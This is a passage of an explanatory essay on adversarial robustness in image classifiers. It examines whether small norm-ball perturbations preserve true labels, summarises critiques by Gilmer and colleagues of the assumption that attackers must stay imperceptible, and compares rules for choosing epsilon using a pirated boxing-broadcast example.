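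Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each point the label of the nearest image. A point less than r from a cat image is more than r from every image of another class, so this classifier labels it "cat". Its robust accuracy is therefore 100% at any radius below r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust training comes from current methods, not the data.

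The proof doesn't show that every point in the ball around a cat is a cat. It takes the original label as correct for the whole ball, which is the assumption in question. A dataset with one-pixel images shows what can go wrong:

- People call a pixel "dark" below a brightness of 0.3 and "light" from 0.3 upwards.
- The dataset contains only pixels of brightness 0.2 and 1.0, so the classes are 0.8 apart.
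- With ε = 0.2, the ball around 0.2 runs from 0 to 0.4, and everything in it from 0.3 upwards is "light".

The distance between the classes in the dataset is four times the radius, yet the label people give the image changes inside the ball. Both can be true because the dataset happens to contain no images near the point where people switch from one label to the other.

On MNIST, too, changes less than half the size of the distance between classes can alter the label people give a digit. Every test digit is more than 0.8 from any training digit of another class, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed people's labels for 21% to 26% of digits at a radius of 0.3, and their attack by hand succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4. They point out that MNIST contains only centred, straightened and nearly black-and-white digits. Even an infinite supply of such digits might never include a grey, altered 5 that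 people can read easily.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured existing images, not the whole distribution behind them. They expect close pairs to be too rare to appear in test sets. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but an attacker searches for rare images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats the gap as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

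The distance between classes also does not fully predict robustness within a dataset. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how an image can lie closer to another class than to the rest of its own, even when the two classes are well separated. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes but different robust accuracies.

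### Does an attacker have to stay unseen?

A radius small enough to hide the perturbation would avoid most of these problems, because people don't relabel an image that looks the same to them. Papers on security often give another reason for requiring imperceptibility, which relies on four steps:

1. An attack succeeds only if no person notices it.
2. The attacker has to start from a particular image and alter it.
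3. The norm ball contains the alterations that people don't notice.
4. The attacker therefore has to stay inside the ball, so robust accuracy measures security.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) disputes all three premises. It sorts possible attackers by what limits them and looks for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
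|---|---|
| an image indistinguishable from a given original | none found |
| any alteration that preserves the content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| anything that doesn't look suspicious | a disguise worn past cameras and security guards |
| anything with the required content | spam or malware |
| anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which an attacker had to be undetectable. Some attackers would benefit from being harder to notice, because they could deny the attack or continue it for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another image. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

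Spammers and malware writers don't need to keep their changes to an input unseen, because they can create the whole input. Even an attacker limited to ordinary images can submit one after another until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on clean inputs make this attack easier.

Their search dates from 2018, and better examples may exist now. Election officials can inspect paper ballots, so the attackers that Kamal and colleagues consider have some reason to hide their changes. But officials have no unaltered copy of the ballot to compare, so the attacker's mark only has to look ordinary, which is a weaker requirement than being indistinguishable from the original.

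A defender of small norm balls can argue that, even without an attacker, a classifier is at fault if it gives different labels to two images that people can't distinguish. Gilmer and colleagues accept that the norm ball is useful because it lets researchers apply a known label to nearby points, and so test a model automatically on images that nobody has labelled. They add that Goodfellow and colleagues intended the ball as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would apply more widely.

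This is a good argument for using the ball as a minimal test, but only at radii that preserve the label. A model that fails at such a radius has a real fault, but passing is little evidence that it resists other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which resists ell_∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least three steps from any bright part of the digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also caused errors, with a median of six attempts per error.

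Passing the test can also cost clean accuracy, so the value of a defence depends on how often attacks occur. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary WideResNet had a clean accuracy of 93.55% and 0% under attack at 8/255. The PGD-trained version had 83.85% and 45.52%. If a share q of images comes from attackers, the two have the same overall accuracy when

93.55 × (1 − q) = 83.85 × (1 − q) + 45.52 × q,

which gives q ≈ 0.18. The robust network makes fewer errors only if attackers send more than about 18% of the images. This assumes that every error is equally harmful and that all attackers stay within the ball. Goodfellow, who is also an author of the critique, recommends choosing between models by estimating the conditions they will face, including how often attackers appear.

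### Rules for choosing ε

A radius no larger than the sensor's precision (one level) leaves the label unchanged, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014, but it excludes nearly every attack researchers now study.

Researchers can set ε at the visibility threshold, the size of the largest perturbation that people fail to notice. This keeps the correct label unchanged without assuming that attackers must hide. The threshold varies with the image, the pattern and the viewing conditions, so a single ell_p radius has to be small enough that people miss even the most noticeable pattern. For the panda photograph, that would mean a radius below 4 levels.

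Label preservation permits visible changes as long as people still give the image the same label. The radius has to be below ε\*(x) for every image, so the image with the smallest ε\*(x) sets the limit. The human study of CIFAR-10 suggests that 8/255 is too large for some images, but it tested only that radius, so it doesn't show how much smaller the radius should be.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from a real system and asking what an attacker can do to it. The limit may be a number of changed pixels or an angle of rotation, or there may be no numerical limit. The attacker's aims also matter. Zhang and Evans assign a weight to each possible mistake, so that calling malware harmless can count for more than calling a harmless program malware. Their training method then concentrates on the mistakes with larger weights.

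Since ε\*(x) varies between images, setting a separate radius for each would keep the most fragile image from limiting the radius for all the others. The Towards Data Science blog post *Adversarial Examples* argues for this after mixing a 0 and a 1 within a radius of 0.3 and getting an image that looks like neither digit. Finding ε\*(x) is difficult because people have to judge altered versions of each image. Qin and colleagues mention a training method by Ding and colleagues that adjusts the radius automatically, using the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output label. This measures the distance to the model's decision boundary, not to the point where people change their answer.

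Reporting accuracy at many radii lets readers choose the radius that suits their purpose and shows where the ranking of models changes. Researchers still have to find the radius at which perturbations begin to change an image's true label. Beyond that radius, the measured errors include both real mistakes and correct answers to the altered images.

### The rules applied to a pirated boxing match

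Suppose a company uses a model to detect illegal copies of a boxing broadcast. A pirate alters the video so that the model doesn't recognise it, but the viewers want to see the fight. The table applies each rule to the frames of this video.

| Rule | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| sensor precision | 1 level | compressing the video again would probably erase the change |
| visibility threshold | a few levels | viewers put up with visible changes |
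| label preservation | the largest change that leaves the fight watchable in every frame | viewers have to judge it |
| attacker's actual limits | no radius, but cropping, borders and filming a screen | each needs its own scale, such as the share of the frame removed |
| radius for each image | larger for close-ups than for wide shots with small boxers | viewers have to judge each kind of shot |
| reported range | a curve from zero to the point where viewers give up | a norm still doesn't cover cropping |

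The attacker's actual limits are the best starting point for choosing a radius. Gilmer and colleagues report that video pirates crop the picture, add backgrounds and film television screens. Even a slight shift of the picture can have a large ell_∞ norm, so a ball large enough to include these alterations would also include frames that show something else.

The company could instead remove more and more of the frame or add wider and wider borders, as pirates do, and measure how often the model still recognises the broadcast, stopping where viewers can no longer follow the fight. It could add an ell_∞ test at one or two radii to check for basic faults in the model. The company would learn almost nothing about whether it can catch the pirates from a good result on that test alone.
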